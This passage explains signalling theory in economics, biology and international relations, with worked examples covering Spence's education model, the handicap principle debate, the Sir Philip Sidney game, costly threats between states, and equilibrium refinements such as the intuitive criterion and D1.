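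How much education type 3 needs depends on who else is in the market. Without type 2, type 3 would need only two units to deter type 1, and would net 2.33 instead of 2. Raising the education expected of type 2 also raises what type 3 needs. If employers expected 1.4 units from type 2, type 2 would net only 1.3 and be more tempted to copy type 3, which would then need 3.4 units. Sobel shows that every type signals at least as much in any other separating equilibrium as in the least-cost one, so no type does better in any of the others.

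A ceiling on the signal can prevent separation at the top. Suppose no school offers more than 1.8 units, so type 3 cannot buy the 3 units it needs to separate from type 2. According to Sobel, there is then an equilibrium in which the lowest types separate and the higher ones pool at the ceiling. If types 2 and 3 are equally common, both buy 1.8 units and earn 2.5, netting 1.6 and 1.9. Type 1 would net only 0.7 by joining them, so it buys no units and nets 1.

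### How much signalling wastes

With three types, type 2 spends 0.5 on education in order to earn 1 more than the lowest type, and type 3 spends 1 to earn 2 more. Each uses up half of what recognition is worth to it. Frankel and Kartik (2026), in *How Wasteful is Signaling?*, call this fraction the *waste ratio*: the cost of a type's signal divided by what the type would gain if it could prove itself for free. They consider a continuous range of types θ starting at zero. If the benefit of being taken for type θ is proportional to θ^β, and type θ's cost for any given signal is proportional to θ^(−σ), the waste ratio for every type is

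β ÷ (β + σ).

Here β measures how steeply rewards rise with perceived type, and σ how quickly the cost advantage grows with actual type. In the textbook case, where the wage is θ and education costs y/θ, both equal 1 and the ratio is one half. Posing as someone slightly more able raises the wage by the difference in ability, and each unit of education costs 1/θ for type θ. To deter imitation, education must rise by θ for each unit of ability. Adding up from zero gives y = θ²/2, at a cost of θ/2, half the wage.

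Harder courses would lead people to take fewer of them but would not reduce the waste. If education became twice as hard for both of Spence's groups, the least-cost threshold would fall from 1 to ½, and Group II would still spend 0.5 to gain 1. Doubling both productivities would double the threshold, the spending and the gain, so the ratio of spending to gain would remain one half. Frankel and Kartik prove that neither difficulty nor stakes affect this ratio, provided that the cost is the product of one factor that depends on the signal and another that depends on the type. A larger cost advantage does reduce the ratio. If Group II's cost alone fell to y/4, its members would spend 0.25 to gain 1.

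Competition for a fixed number of prizes increases the waste. With one prize, N candidates, uniformly distributed abilities and σ = 1, the ratio is (N − 1)/N, which is 50 per cent with two candidates and 90 per cent with ten.

The waste ratio compares signalling with free proof of ability, which nobody can have, and it leaves out any use that others make of the information. In Spence's 1981 paper, the output gained from sorting can exceed what signalling uses up if the two groups suit different jobs. Suppose the groups are equal in size. In the job that suits them, Group I workers still produce 1 and Group II workers 2, but either group produces only 0.2 in the other job. Without signals, the employer does best by putting everyone in Group II's job, where average output is 1.1. With least-cost signalling, everyone goes to the right job and average output is 1.5. Education uses up 0.25 of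 this, leaving 1.25, still more than 1.1. Frankel and Kartik likewise find that separation can beat pooling when firms tailor their investments to the workers they hire, if abilities are spread widely enough or the cost advantage grows fast enough.

Taxing the signal can reduce the waste without losing the information. Spence's 1981 paper derives the best such tax for a richer model, with the revenue returned as a flat subsidy. In the simple example with equal groups, a tax of 1 per unit raises the cost of education to 2y for Group I and 1.5y for Group II. The least-cost threshold falls from 1 to 0.5. Each member of Group II spends 0.25 on education and 0.5 on tax. Sharing the revenue equally gives every applicant 0.25. Each member of Group II nets 1.5, as before the tax, and each member of Group I nets 1.25 instead of 1.

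Some of the harm does not show up in total spending. An able applicant from a poor family may face a cost of y instead of y/2. At a threshold of 1.5, they would net only 0.5 by getting educated, which is less than the Group I wage they can earn without it, so they don't get educated. The signal separates people with low costs from people with high costs, and it identifies ability only to the extent that able people have lower costs. Spence warned in 1981 that able people with high schooling costs may lose a great deal.

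### When imitation gets cheaper

A technology that lowers the cost of a signal for everyone can still raise the cost that honest signallers bear. Suppose a writing tool cuts the cost of a job application of quality y from y to 0.8y for Group I, and from 0.5y to 0.45y for Group II. The lowest y that deters Group I from imitating Group II rises from 1 to 1.25, so Group II's cost rises from 0.5 to about 0.56. If the tool made the two groups' costs equal, no application could separate them. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses firms that sell AI help with such applications. In its model, weaker applicants save more effort than stronger ones, and welfare can fall even if employers still identify everyone's ability correctly.

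Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the arrival of an AI tool for writing cover letters on an online labour platform. The correlation between how closely a letter matched the job and whether the applicant got a callback fell by 52 per cent, and employers turned to work histories instead. This is consistent with a shrinking difference in costs between the types. Losing a signal can do harm, even if the signal was wasteful. *Making Talk Cheap* (2025) estimates a Spence-type model of the same market and reports that hiring becomes far less meritocratic in a simulation without the signal.

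### A procedure for other cases

The same calculation applies to any action that might distinguish a better type from a worse one.

1. For each type, find the gain from being believed. This is its payoff if the receiver takes it for the better type, minus its payoff if the receiver takes it for the worse one.
2. For each type, find the cost of the signal beyond what that type would have done anyway. Include time and effort, and subtract any side benefits.
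3. Check that the gain exceeds the cost for the better type and falls short of it for the worse type.
4. If the signal comes in different amounts, find the smallest that deters the worse type and the largest that the better type would pay for. Then check that some available amount lies between them. With more than two types, work upwards from the lowest.

The first four rows below use figures from Spence's model and the used-car market. The last is an invented case of a shopkeeper who pays to fit out rented premises and wants the landlord to believe that the business will stay.

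| Signal | Better type: gain, cost | Worse type: gain, cost | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 units of education | 1, 0.75 | 1, 1.5 | Yes |
| 3 units of education | 1, 1.5 | 1, 3 | No, neither type would buy it |
| Warranty costing lemon owners 7,000 dollars | 6,000, 1,000 | 6,000, 7,000 | Yes |
| Warranty costing lemon owners 4,000 dollars | 6,000, 1,000 | 6,000, 4,000 | No, both types would offer it |
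| Fitting out a shop | 5,000, 2,000 | 800, 2,000 | Yes |

The fit-out costs both shopkeepers the same, but the one who plans to leave soon would gain too little from the landlord's trust to justify the expense. The procedure therefore lists gains and costs separately for each type.

A signal that passes the test may still go unused, as in the pooling equilibrium where nobody buys education.

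## Finding who has to pay the cost

A signal separates the types only if copying it is not worthwhile for the worse type. The better type does not necessarily have to pay anything. Peach owners spent 1,000 dollars honouring their warranties, but if peaches never broke down, they would have spent nothing and lemon owners would still have had the same reason not to copy them. Spence's able applicants did have to pay something, because education still had a cost for them, though a lower one than for other applicants.

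Biologists have argued for fifty years over which of these cases is typical of honest signals. If honesty requires the signaller to waste resources, an observer should not trust a cheap signal. If it doesn't, the observer should ask what the signal would have cost a liar.

### The handicap principle

Zahavi began with a conflict of interest between peahens, which do better with healthy mates, and unhealthy males, which do better if they can pass for healthy ones. A display that any male could produce should therefore soon stop indicating health. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, reject Zahavi's solution but quote it at length. Zahavi regarded the peacock's tail as a test, and a male with a long one as an individual "which has survived a test".

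A hypothetical example shows why the idea is appealing. Suppose half of all young males are strong, and that among long-tailed males, 80 per cent of the strong and 20 per cent of the weak survive to the breeding season. Out of 100 long-tailed males, 40 strong and 10 weak ones survive, so a female who picks a long-tailed survivor gets a strong mate 80 per cent of the time. If short-tailed males survive at rates of 90 and 80 per cent, a female who picks a short-tailed survivor gets a strong mate only 53 per cent of the time. No male has to know his own strength or adjust his tail to it. Predators kill most of the weak long-tailed males, and they can do so only because the tail is dangerous.

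The problem appears in the next generation, because a strong father passes on his long tail as well as his strength. In this example, a strong son with a long tail survives no more often than a weak son with a short one. John Maynard Smith raised this objection early on, and according to Penn and Számadó, three early models failed to support Zahavi's proposal.

In 1977 Zahavi offered a second version, in which males adjust their displays to their condition because the same display costs a weak male more. He wrote that such a signal might work "with very small cost". But he continued to defend the broader claim that all reliable signals must be costly, and that their wastefulness makes them reliable.

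### Grafen's model

Alan Grafen's 1990 model persuaded many biologists that Zahavi had been right. Grafen assumed that males differ in quality, that each male chooses how much to advertise according to his quality, and that advertising reduces survival, more so for worse males. Females see only the advertisement and respond to the quality they infer from it. Grafen concluded that at equilibrium signals are honest and costly, and that they cost worse males more.

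*Honest signalling made simple*, by Chisausky, Bergstrom and colleagues, gives the survival probability in Grafen's model as quality raised to the power of signal strength, or q^s. Grafen's males vary continuously in quality, but two types are enough to show how the formula works. Suppose q is 0.9 for a strong male and 0.5 for a weak one. With no display, both are certain to survive. Their survival probabilities fall to 0.9 and 0.5 with a display of size 1, and to 0.81 and 0.25 with a display of size 2.

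Suppose a surviving male gets two matings if females think he is strong and one if they think he is weak. A weak male who copies a display of size s expects 2 × 0.5^s matings, compared with 1 if he does not display. A display of size 1 is just enough to deter him, assuming he does not display when both options give him the same expected number of matings. A strong male who makes this display expects 2 × 0.9 = 1.8 matings and gives up a tenth of his chance of survival.

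Grafen wrote that "only costs enforce honesty" and declared Zahavi's main claims vindicated. Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi for doubting him. But Grafen's model did not solve the problem of inherited tails, because it contained no genetics, and in his companion genetic model a male's quality came from his environment. Penn and Számadó also cite a later analysis in which Nöldeke and Samuelson found a signalling equilibrium only when females did not share the cost of the male's advertising.

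### When the honest signal is free

The strong male loses a tenth of his survival because q^s is below 1 for every male whenever s is above zero. Suppose instead that a strong male can grow a display of size 1 at no risk, while the weak male's survival stays as before. The weak male still gains nothing by copying, females still identify the strong male, and the strong male's expected matings rise from 1.8 to 2.

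In *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language* (2001), Lachmann, Szamado and Bergstrom constructed honest equilibria with cost-free signals for Grafen's game and for H. C. J. Godfray's model of begging chicks. Chisausky and colleagues trace Grafen's finding that honest signalling is costly to the survival formula he chose. They cite Hurd (1995), among others, for the underlying point that the potential cost of deception prevents cheating, regardless of the cost to honest senders.

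A small game with invented payoffs separates the two costs. Two animals, a sender and a receiver, meet over some food. The sender is strong with probability 0.4 and weak with probability 0.6, and it may wear a dark badge. The receiver can yield, which is worth 0, or fight, which is worth 3 against a weak sender and −4 against a strong one. The sender gets 3 if the receiver yields and 0 if the receiver fights, because a weak sender runs away and a strong one suffers injuries that cancel out the value of the food.

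Suppose the badge costs a strong sender nothing, while a weak sender who wore one would lose 5 in attacks from other animals. If only strong senders wear it, receivers yield to the badge and fight anyone without it. A strong sender gets 3 with the badge and 0 without. A weak sender gets 0 without it and would get 3 − 5 = −2 with it. Nobody gains by switching, and nobody pays for a signal. Changing the costs gives other results:

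| Badge's cost to a strong sender | Badge's cost to a weak sender | Can it separate them? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | Yes, and honest senders pay nothing |
| 2 | 5 | Yes, and honest senders pay 2 |
| −1 (the badge is useful in itself) | 5 | Yes, and honest senders gain 1 |
| 2 | 2 | No, weak senders would copy it |

Raising the badge's cost for strong senders does not make it more reliable. In the last row, the badge costs every sender 2 and is still unreliable.

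A signal can be free for honest senders but costly for liars if it is a by-product of the quality it indicates. *Cue-driven microbial cooperation and communication* describes a simulation of bacteria in which cooperating cells give off a baseline signal at no cost, while liars incur a cost to produce it. Liars appeared only where signalling and responding both had low costs, and even there they were very rare.

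The same reasoning applies to signals of varying strength. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* gives a general formula for them. Suppose a chick in condition q asks for an amount of food z, which benefits it by B(z), while its parent would prefer to give it ẑ. For the chick to ask for exactly ẑ, its request must also bring some gain or loss T. Close to ẑ, when gains and losses simply add up, T has the form

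T = D(q) − B′(ẑ)(z − ẑ) − (½B″(ẑ) + ε)(z − ẑ)² + …, with ε > 0.

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit. The second term cancels what the chick would gain by asking for slightly more, and the third ensures that ẑ is its best request and not its worst. D(q) is what an honest chick gains or loses by signalling. It can be positive, zero or negative, because adding a constant does not change which request is best.

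Suppose B(z) = 10z − z² and the parent prefers to give 3 units. At 3 units, the marginal value of food to the chick is 4. If begging costs 4 per unit, the chick asks for 3, at a total cost of 12, and nets 21 − 12 = 9. If the first three units are free and each further unit costs 4, the chick still asks for 3, because a fourth would add 3 in benefit and cost 4. It then incurs no cost and nets 21.

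The amount of food a chick can beg for at no cost has to depend on its hunger, though. If the parent prefers to give a less hungry chick only 2 units, begging for more than 2 must be costly for that chick. When all chicks face the same costs, a hungrier chick begging for 3 units also bears the cost that stops the less hungry one at 2. So Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019), in *One problem, too many solutions*, find that the classic prediction of costly begging holds only if the cost of a signal does not depend on the chick's condition.

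Penn and Számadó conclude that biologists should abandon the handicap principle. They argue that Grafen's model supports only Zahavi's second hypothesis, in which males invest efficiently and signals evolve despite their costs, not because of them. Chisausky and colleagues accept that honest signals can be cost-free but defend a narrower handicap hypothesis, that costly signals can be honest if they cost dishonest senders more. They see cost-free and costly signals as two ends of a scale. An honest sender's cost depends on how sharply costs rise at the point where the signal would become dishonest.

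The two sides largely agree on the mathematics, and both reject the claim that an honest signal must be wasteful. A single valid counterexample refutes that claim, but no model can settle how often real signals are free.

Some supposed indices may also depend on the cost of lying. A red deer's deep roar indicates a large body, apparently because of a physical constraint. Chisausky and colleagues point out that a stag could in principle grow a longer neck and roar more deeply without becoming a better fighter. They suggest that stags don't do this because the longer neck would harm them in other ways more than the bluff would help them.

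Cost-free honest signalling is vulnerable when the penalty for lying comes from other animals. In the badge game, some animals must keep attacking badge wearers even though all the wearers are strong. If these attacks are risky and never expose a liar, the attackers would do better to stop, and weak animals could then wear the badge safely. The penalty is credible only if testing a badge carries little risk or there are enough liars to make testing worthwhile.

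### Different benefits instead of different costs

Honesty does not require a difference in costs, as the example of the two shopkeepers showed. *The signalling game between plants and pollinators* contrasts Spence's game, where the types differ in cost, with Maynard Smith's Sir Philip Sidney game, where they differ in benefit. Sidney was an Elizabethan soldier and poet who, according to legend, gave his water to another wounded man who needed it more.

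*Maynard Smith revisited* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2025) sets out the payoffs. A donor has water, and a beneficiary knows whether it is thirsty. The donor survives with probability 1 if it keeps the water and U if it gives it away. The beneficiary survives with probability 1 if it gets the water. Without it, a thirsty beneficiary dies and one that is not thirsty survives with probability V. The two are relatives, so each counts the other's survival as worth r times its own.

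Let U = 0.7, V = 0.8 and r = ½. Giving the water away costs the donor 0.3, which the beneficiary counts as a loss of 0.15. Before any cost of signalling, the transfer is worth:

| | To the beneficiary | To the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficiary is thirsty | 1 − 0.15 = 0.85 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 |
| Beneficiary is not thirsty | 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05 | 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2 |

The donor wants to give water only to a thirsty relative, but a relative who isn't thirsty wants it too. If asking costs either of them 0.1, only the thirsty one will ask, because the water is worth only 0.05 to the other. The honest sender does pay a cost here, and a liar would pay the same.

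If relatives' interests are close enough, requests can be honest even when asking is free. If V rises to 0.9, a beneficiary that is not thirsty gains 0.1 from the water but counts 0.15 for the donor's loss, so it would not ask even if asking were free. Bergstrom and Lachmann, in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap*, show that honest free signals are possible in this game under very general conditions and leave everyone better off than the costly signals others had studied.

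Signals that cost too little for complete honesty may still carry information. With V back at 0.8, suppose asking costs 0.02 and a quarter of beneficiaries are thirsty. In a semi-separating equilibrium, every thirsty beneficiary asks, and so does a third of the rest. Half of those who ask are then thirsty, so the donor is indifferent between giving and refusing, and it gives to 40 per cent of them. A beneficiary that is not thirsty expects to gain 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 by asking, which equals the cost of asking. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in the Sidney game and found that it was far more likely to lead to this kind of partial honesty than to handicap signalling.

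There may also be no signalling. If at least half of beneficiaries are thirsty, the donor in this example does no worse by giving to everyone, so nobody needs to ask. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi argue that such silent outcomes are usual and that the game offers no incentive for honest signals. They had pairs of learning programs play 500 rounds, and repeated this 1,000 times for each of three sets of payoffs. With U = 0.9, V = 0.1 and r = 0.8, for example, the donor learned to always give in 94.6 per cent of runs.

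Their payoffs don't support such a broad conclusion. In two of the three sets, the donor does best to give whether or not the beneficiary is thirsty, and in the third it does best to keep the water either way, so no donor in those games had any use for a signal. They also argue that asking never benefits the one who asks, but they hold the donor's action fixed, when the purpose of asking is to change it.

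### Measuring who pays in animals

Signalling in the paper wasp *Polistes dominulus* is close to the badge game. Wasps with more broken dark spots on their faces fight better. Citing work by Tibbetts and others, Chisausky and colleagues report that the markings probably take very few resources to produce, but that other wasps are much more aggressive towards poor fighters with the faces of good ones. This difference in treatment between honest and dishonest wasps is the quantity that matters to the theory, and a study of the resources needed to produce the markings would have missed it.

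Experiments with blue jays directly varied the cost of signalling. According to Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, honesty persisted when the cost was high and disappeared when it was low. This is good evidence that costs can keep signals honest, but it does not show that honest birds have to bear them, because a general rise in cost affects honest and dishonest senders alike. To tell the two theories apart, an experimenter would have to change the cost of honest signals while holding the cost of dishonest ones constant, and then do the reverse.

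Nestlings use little energy to beg, which led some researchers to doubt that costly signalling could explain begging. Bergstrom and Lachmann reply that begging can be honest without being costly. Energy may also be the wrong thing to measure, since a noisy chick can attract predators.

Survival figures can also be misleading. Penn and Számadó note that males with larger sexual displays often survive better than other males. The displays may still lower survival, because stronger males may grow larger ones. An honest display can even lower a strong male's survival more than it would lower a weak male's. Suppose a display raises a surviving male's matings from one to two, but lowers a strong male's chance of survival from 0.8 to 0.55 and a weak male's from 0.3 to 0.1. The strong male loses more survival (0.25 compared with 0.2), but his expected matings rise from 0.8 to 1.1, while the weak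 male's would fall from 0.3 to 0.2. A biologist who compared only the losses in survival would wrongly conclude that the signal could not be honest.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Political scientists draw a similar distinction for governments that want to show they will fight. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, separates *sinking costs*, such as paying to mobilise troops, from *tying hands*, which means creating a penalty that a leader will suffer only if they don't follow through. For example, voters might punish a leader who backs down after a public threat.

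Suppose keeping a territory in peace is worth 10 to a resolute leader and 4 to an irresolute one. If a rival attacks, the resolute leader fights and gets 2, while the irresolute leader surrenders the territory and gets 0. The rival always attacks a leader it thinks is irresolute, but attacks one it thinks is resolute only 30 per cent of the time.

The irresolute leader gains 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 on average from being believed, so a resolute leader can deter imitation by sinking 2.8. This leaves the resolute leader with 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 − 2.8 = 4.8. With tied hands and a penalty of 10 for backing down, a bluff is worth 2.8 − 0.3 × 10 = −0.2 to the irresolute leader, who does better to stay quiet. The resolute leader never backs down, so never incurs the penalty and nets 7.6.

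The penalty for backing down deters bluffs only because the rival sometimes attacks despite the threat. If the rival never did, no bluffer would have to back down.

Tied hands can also lead to war. If fighting would leave the irresolute leader with −5, that leader would rather fight than take a penalty of 10. Making the threat is then worth 2.8 − 0.3 × 5 = 1.3, so the irresolute leader makes it too and fights if the rival attacks. In Fearon's model too, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, but at a greater risk of war. They do not bluff with either kind of signal. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) argues that mobilisation works as both kinds of signal, because it costs money whatever happens and also raises the chance of winning a war. Leaders in his model can bluff.

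*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) adds two kinds of cost. *Installment costs*, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, fall due later whatever the sender does. The sender pays *reducible costs* up front but recovers them by carrying out the threat. For example, a country that builds bomb shelters makes a future war less costly for itself.

Quek tested all four on 1,707 American adults, each of whom read about a country threatening war over a piece of territory. The description assigned the threat one kind of cost, at a level of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. Participants then rated how likely the country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6. The average ratings were:

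| Kind of cost | Cost of 0 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs made threats 0.85 points more credible than threats without costs, and high tied-hands costs made them 0.46 points more credible. Low costs of either kind had no statistically significant effect. Only reducible costs made threats more credible at both high and low levels.

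The tied-hands ratings are higher throughout, even at a cost of 0, where they differ from the sunk-cost ratings by about a point. The wording alone seems to have affected people's answers, so the higher ratings do not show that tying hands works better. The changes within each row are more informative than the differences between rows.

With reducible costs, a sender who is challenged gets the money back by fighting and loses it by backing down. Oddly, a sender whose threat succeeds also loses the money, because they never have to fight.

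Participants in this survey judged threats without having to act on them. In an earlier study, Quek had people play signalling games for money. Senders with high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts, but receivers were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had done so.

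## Choosing among several equilibria

The used-car market and Spence's market each had several equilibria because a modeller can often find some belief about an unused signal that deters every sender from using it. Almost any pattern of behaviour is then an equilibrium, as long as no type would gain by sending an unused signal if the receiver responded by assuming the worst about the sender.

Since the 1980s game theorists have proposed rules, called *refinements*, for discarding equilibria that rest on implausible beliefs. Cho and Kreps (1987) introduced the best known refinement in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* and illustrated it with a game in which one player chooses what to have for breakfast.

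### The beer-quiche game

The sender is surly with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and has either beer or quiche for breakfast. Surly senders prefer beer and weak ones prefer quiche. The receiver sees the breakfast and decides whether to challenge the sender to a duel. The preferred breakfast is worth 1 to the sender and avoiding a duel is worth 2, so the sender's payoffs are:

| | Beer, no duel | Beer, duel | Quiche, no duel | Quiche, duel |
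|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surly sender | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Weak sender | 2 | 0 | 3 | 1 |

The receiver gets 1 for duelling a weak sender or leaving a surly one alone, and 0 otherwise. It therefore duels if it thinks the sender is more likely to be weak than surly.

The two types cannot separate in equilibrium. If surly senders drank beer and weak senders ate quiche, the receiver would duel everyone who ate quiche, so weak senders would get 1 when they could get 2 by switching to beer. But there are two pooling equilibria, in which both types choose the same breakfast.

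In one equilibrium, every sender drinks beer. The receiver learns nothing from this, so it still puts the chance that the sender is weak at 0.1 and does not duel. If a sender ate quiche, the receiver would assume the sender was weak and duel. Surly senders get a payoff of 3 and weak ones get 2, and a weak sender who switched to quiche would get only 1.

In the other equilibrium, everyone eats quiche, and the receiver would duel anyone who drank beer. Weak senders get 3 and surly ones get 2. A surly sender who switched to beer would get only 1. This equilibrium holds only if the receiver thinks an unexpected beer drinker is at least as likely to be weak as surly, although surly senders are the ones who like beer.

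### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps's *intuitive criterion* rejects the quiche equilibrium. The test has four steps.

1. Write down what each type gets in the equilibrium. Here weak senders get 3 and surly ones get 2.
2. Take a signal that nobody sends and find the most each type could get from it, if the receiver responded sensibly to some belief. Beer could bring a weak sender 2 at most and a surly one 3.
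3. Rule out any type whose best possible result is worse than its equilibrium payoff. This rules out weak senders, who could only lose by drinking beer.
4. Suppose the receiver believes that the signal came from one of the remaining types. If some type would then be sure to gain by sending it, reject the equilibrium. A receiver who knows that beer drinkers are surly does not duel them, so a surly sender gets 3 instead of 2.

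Wolitzky describes the reasoning as an implicit speech in which the beer drinker argues that a weak person would have no reason to drink beer and say this, so the observer should conclude that the drinker is surly.

The beer equilibrium passes the same test. A surly sender already gets 3 and could get at most 2 from quiche, so the receiver may conclude that anyone eating quiche is weak. The receiver then duels them, so a weak sender who switches to quiche gets 1 instead of 2. The criterion therefore selects the beer equilibrium, but the receiver still can't tell the types apart, because both types choose the same breakfast in either equilibrium.

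In Spence's model with two types, the criterion leaves only the least-cost separating outcome. Suppose the groups separate at 1.5 units of education, where Group II nets 1.25. A member of Group I who bought 1.2 units would net at most 0.8, less than the 1 they already get, so the employer should take anyone with 1.2 units for a member of Group II. A member of Group II could then buy 1.2 units, earn 2 and net 1.4, so the threshold of 1.5 does not survive. Pooling fails in a similar way. With equal groups and no education, everyone earns 1.5. A member of Group I who bought 0.8 units would net at most 1.2, while a member of Group II would net 1.6 if the employer recognised them.

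### When most senders are weak

If two thirds of senders are weak, neither pooling equilibrium exists. When all senders eat the same breakfast, the receiver learns nothing from it and duels everyone. Senders who face a duel anyway would eat the breakfast they prefer, so surly senders would deviate from pooling on quiche and weak senders would deviate from pooling on beer. Full separation fails as before.

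In the only equilibrium, surly senders always drink beer and weak ones drink it with probability b. The receiver duels everyone who eats quiche and duels beer drinkers with probability d. The value of b makes the receiver indifferent between dueling a beer drinker and not, and the value of d makes weak senders indifferent between beer and quiche.

- The receiver must be indifferent about duelling a beer drinker, because otherwise it would always duel them or never do so. The chance that a beer drinker is weak must therefore be one half: ⅔b ÷ (⅔b + ⅓) = ½, which gives b = ½.
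- Weak senders must be indifferent between the breakfasts. Quiche brings them 1 and a certain duel, while beer brings 2(1 − d). The two are equal when d = ½.

Surly senders get 1 + 2 × ½ = 2 from beer and would get 0 from quiche, so they choose beer. Of every six senders, two surly and two weak ones drink beer, and two weak ones eat quiche.

Seeing beer lowers the receiver's estimate of the chance that the sender is weak from two thirds to one half, but this does not help the receiver. It makes the right decision two thirds of the time, as it would by duelling everyone. Surly senders gain, getting 2 instead of the 1 they would get if the receiver could not see breakfast. Refinements rule nothing out here, because senders choose both breakfasts, so Bayes' rule determines every belief.

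### Three or more types

The intuitive criterion weakens when there are more types, because it rules out a type only if even the most favourable belief would leave that type worse off than in equilibrium. Take the three workers with productivities of 1, 2 and 3, whose education costs y, y/2 and y/3. Suppose employers expect 1.4 units from type 2 and 3.4 from type 3, more than either needs to separate. Type 2 could save money by buying 1.2 units. But if the employer took a worker with 1.2 units for type 3, even type 1 would net 3 − 1.2 = 1.8 instead of 1. The criterion therefore does not rule out type 1, and the employer can still treat 1.2 units as a sign of low ability.

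The *D1 criterion* compares how readily the types would switch. For an unused signal s, let D(t, s) be the responses that would make type t strictly better off than in equilibrium, and D⁰(t, s) those that would leave it exactly as well off. The receiver should give type t no weight if there is another type t′ for which

D(t, s) ∪ D⁰(t, s) ⊆ D(t′, s).

In other words, every response that would make t willing to send the signal would make t′ eager to. In the example, the response is a wage:

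| | Equilibrium payoff | Cost of 1.2 units | Lowest wage at which it would switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
| Type 2 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.9 |
| Type 3 | 1.87 | 0.4 | 2.27 |

Any wage that would tempt type 1 or type 3 to choose 1.2 units would also tempt type 2. The employer should therefore conclude that a worker with 1.2 units is type 2 and pay 2. Type 2 would then net 1.4 instead of 1.3, which rules out the wasteful equilibrium.

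D1 grew out of the "divine equilibrium" that Banks and Sobel introduced in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games* (1987). Divinity is weaker than D1. It bars the receiver from raising the probability of the less eager type relative to the more eager one, but does not require the receiver to cut that probability to zero. D1 selects the least-cost separating outcome in Spence's model for any number of types. Cho and Sobel (1990) extended that result to other games with single crossing in which all types rank the receiver's responses alike and prefer higher ones.

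Outside such games D1 may not be enough. In an example from Wolitzky, firms of high, medium and low quality decide whether to hire a worker, who wants to match effort to the firm's quality. No firm hires, because the worker would assume that any firm that did was low-quality and would make low effort. Suppose the worker made medium or low effort with equal probability. A low-quality firm would break even by hiring, and a medium-quality firm would gain. If the worker made high effort a fifth of the time and low effort otherwise, the low-quality firm would again break even, but the high-quality firm would gain and the medium-quality firm would lose. No single type gains every time the low-quality firm breaks even, so D1 allows the worker's belief. A stricter rule called *never a weak best response*, or NWBR, forbids it, because at least one other type gains each time.

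### The Stiglitz critique

Both the intuitive criterion and D1 select separation in Spence's market, no matter how rare the less able workers are. When these workers (Group I) make up one per cent of applicants, the criteria rule out an equilibrium that pays everyone 1.99 and select one that leaves the more able workers (Group II) with 1.5. Cho and Kreps conceded that their criterion was "not completely intuitive" and reported an objection from Joseph Stiglitz that explains what goes wrong.

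In *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, Zeng (2025) works through the objection in this market. Suppose nobody is buying education and then an applicant appears with 0.015 units.

1. A member of Group I would net at most 2 − 0.015 = 1.985, less than 1.99. A member of Group II could net 2 − 0.0075 = 1.9925. The intuitive criterion therefore identifies the applicant as Group II.
2. If members of Group II can prove themselves so cheaply, they will all do it. Anyone still without education must then belong to Group I, and employers will pay them 1.
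3. Members of Group I would rather buy 0.015 units than earn 1, so they will copy.
4. Once everyone buys 0.015 units, the wage for that amount is 1.99 again. Group II nets 1.9825, less than it had at the start, and has no reason to begin.

The criterion changes the employer's belief about applicants with a little education but not its belief about everyone else, so the two beliefs are inconsistent. Wolitzky puts the objection in terms of the implicit speech, arguing that if senders can make speeches, the modeller should include in the game both the speeches and what receivers infer from silence.

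The critique is much weaker in the beer-quiche game. Suppose surly senders leave the quiche equilibrium for beer. The receiver will then duel anyone who eats quiche, so weak senders will switch to beer too. But nine tenths of beer drinkers will be surly, so the receiver will not duel them, and surly senders will still gain by switching, getting 3 instead of 2. The same check works for any equilibrium that a refinement rejects. A modeller can let the other types respond and see whether the type that switched first would still want to.

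Zeng proposes choosing between whole equilibria instead of adjusting one belief at a time, and calls the chosen equilibrium the most "persuasive". In Spence's two-type market, this is the equilibrium that is better for Group II. That means pooling if Group I is at most half of the population, and least-cost separation otherwise.

With three types the argument needs an extra step. Let 35 per cent of workers be type 1, 20 per cent type 2 and 45 per cent type 3. If nobody gets education, everyone earns 2.1. In a rival equilibrium, types 2 and 3 both get enough education to deter type 1, and they net 1.85 and 2.13. (Zeng prints the amount as 1.1 units, but these payoffs require about 1.69.) Type 3 prefers the rival equilibrium and type 2 does not. But once type 3 gets education, a worker without it must be type 1 or type 2 and earns only 1.36, so type 2 gets education too. Least-cost separation,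 which D1 would select, gives the three types 1, 1.5 and 2, all less than the 2.1 they would earn if nobody got education.

Zeng's rule selects nothing in some games, because the equilibria form a cycle in which each is less persuasive than another. It also assumes that receivers expect senders to coordinate on the equilibrium that the highest type likes best, which is a claim about behaviour that needs evidence.

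### Learning and costly monitoring

Another reply to Stiglitz explains where beliefs about unused signals come from. Wolitzky describes models by Fudenberg and He and by Clark and Fudenberg in which a large population of senders and receivers learns from experience. Newcomers experiment, so every signal is sometimes sent, and receivers learn which types tend to send it. If everyone eats quiche, a surly newcomer could gain by trying beer but a weak one could not, so most of the beer drinkers receivers meet would be surly. Clark and Fudenberg's model yields a rule that is stricter than the intuitive criterion in every signalling game and agrees with D1 when all types value the receiver's responses in the same way.

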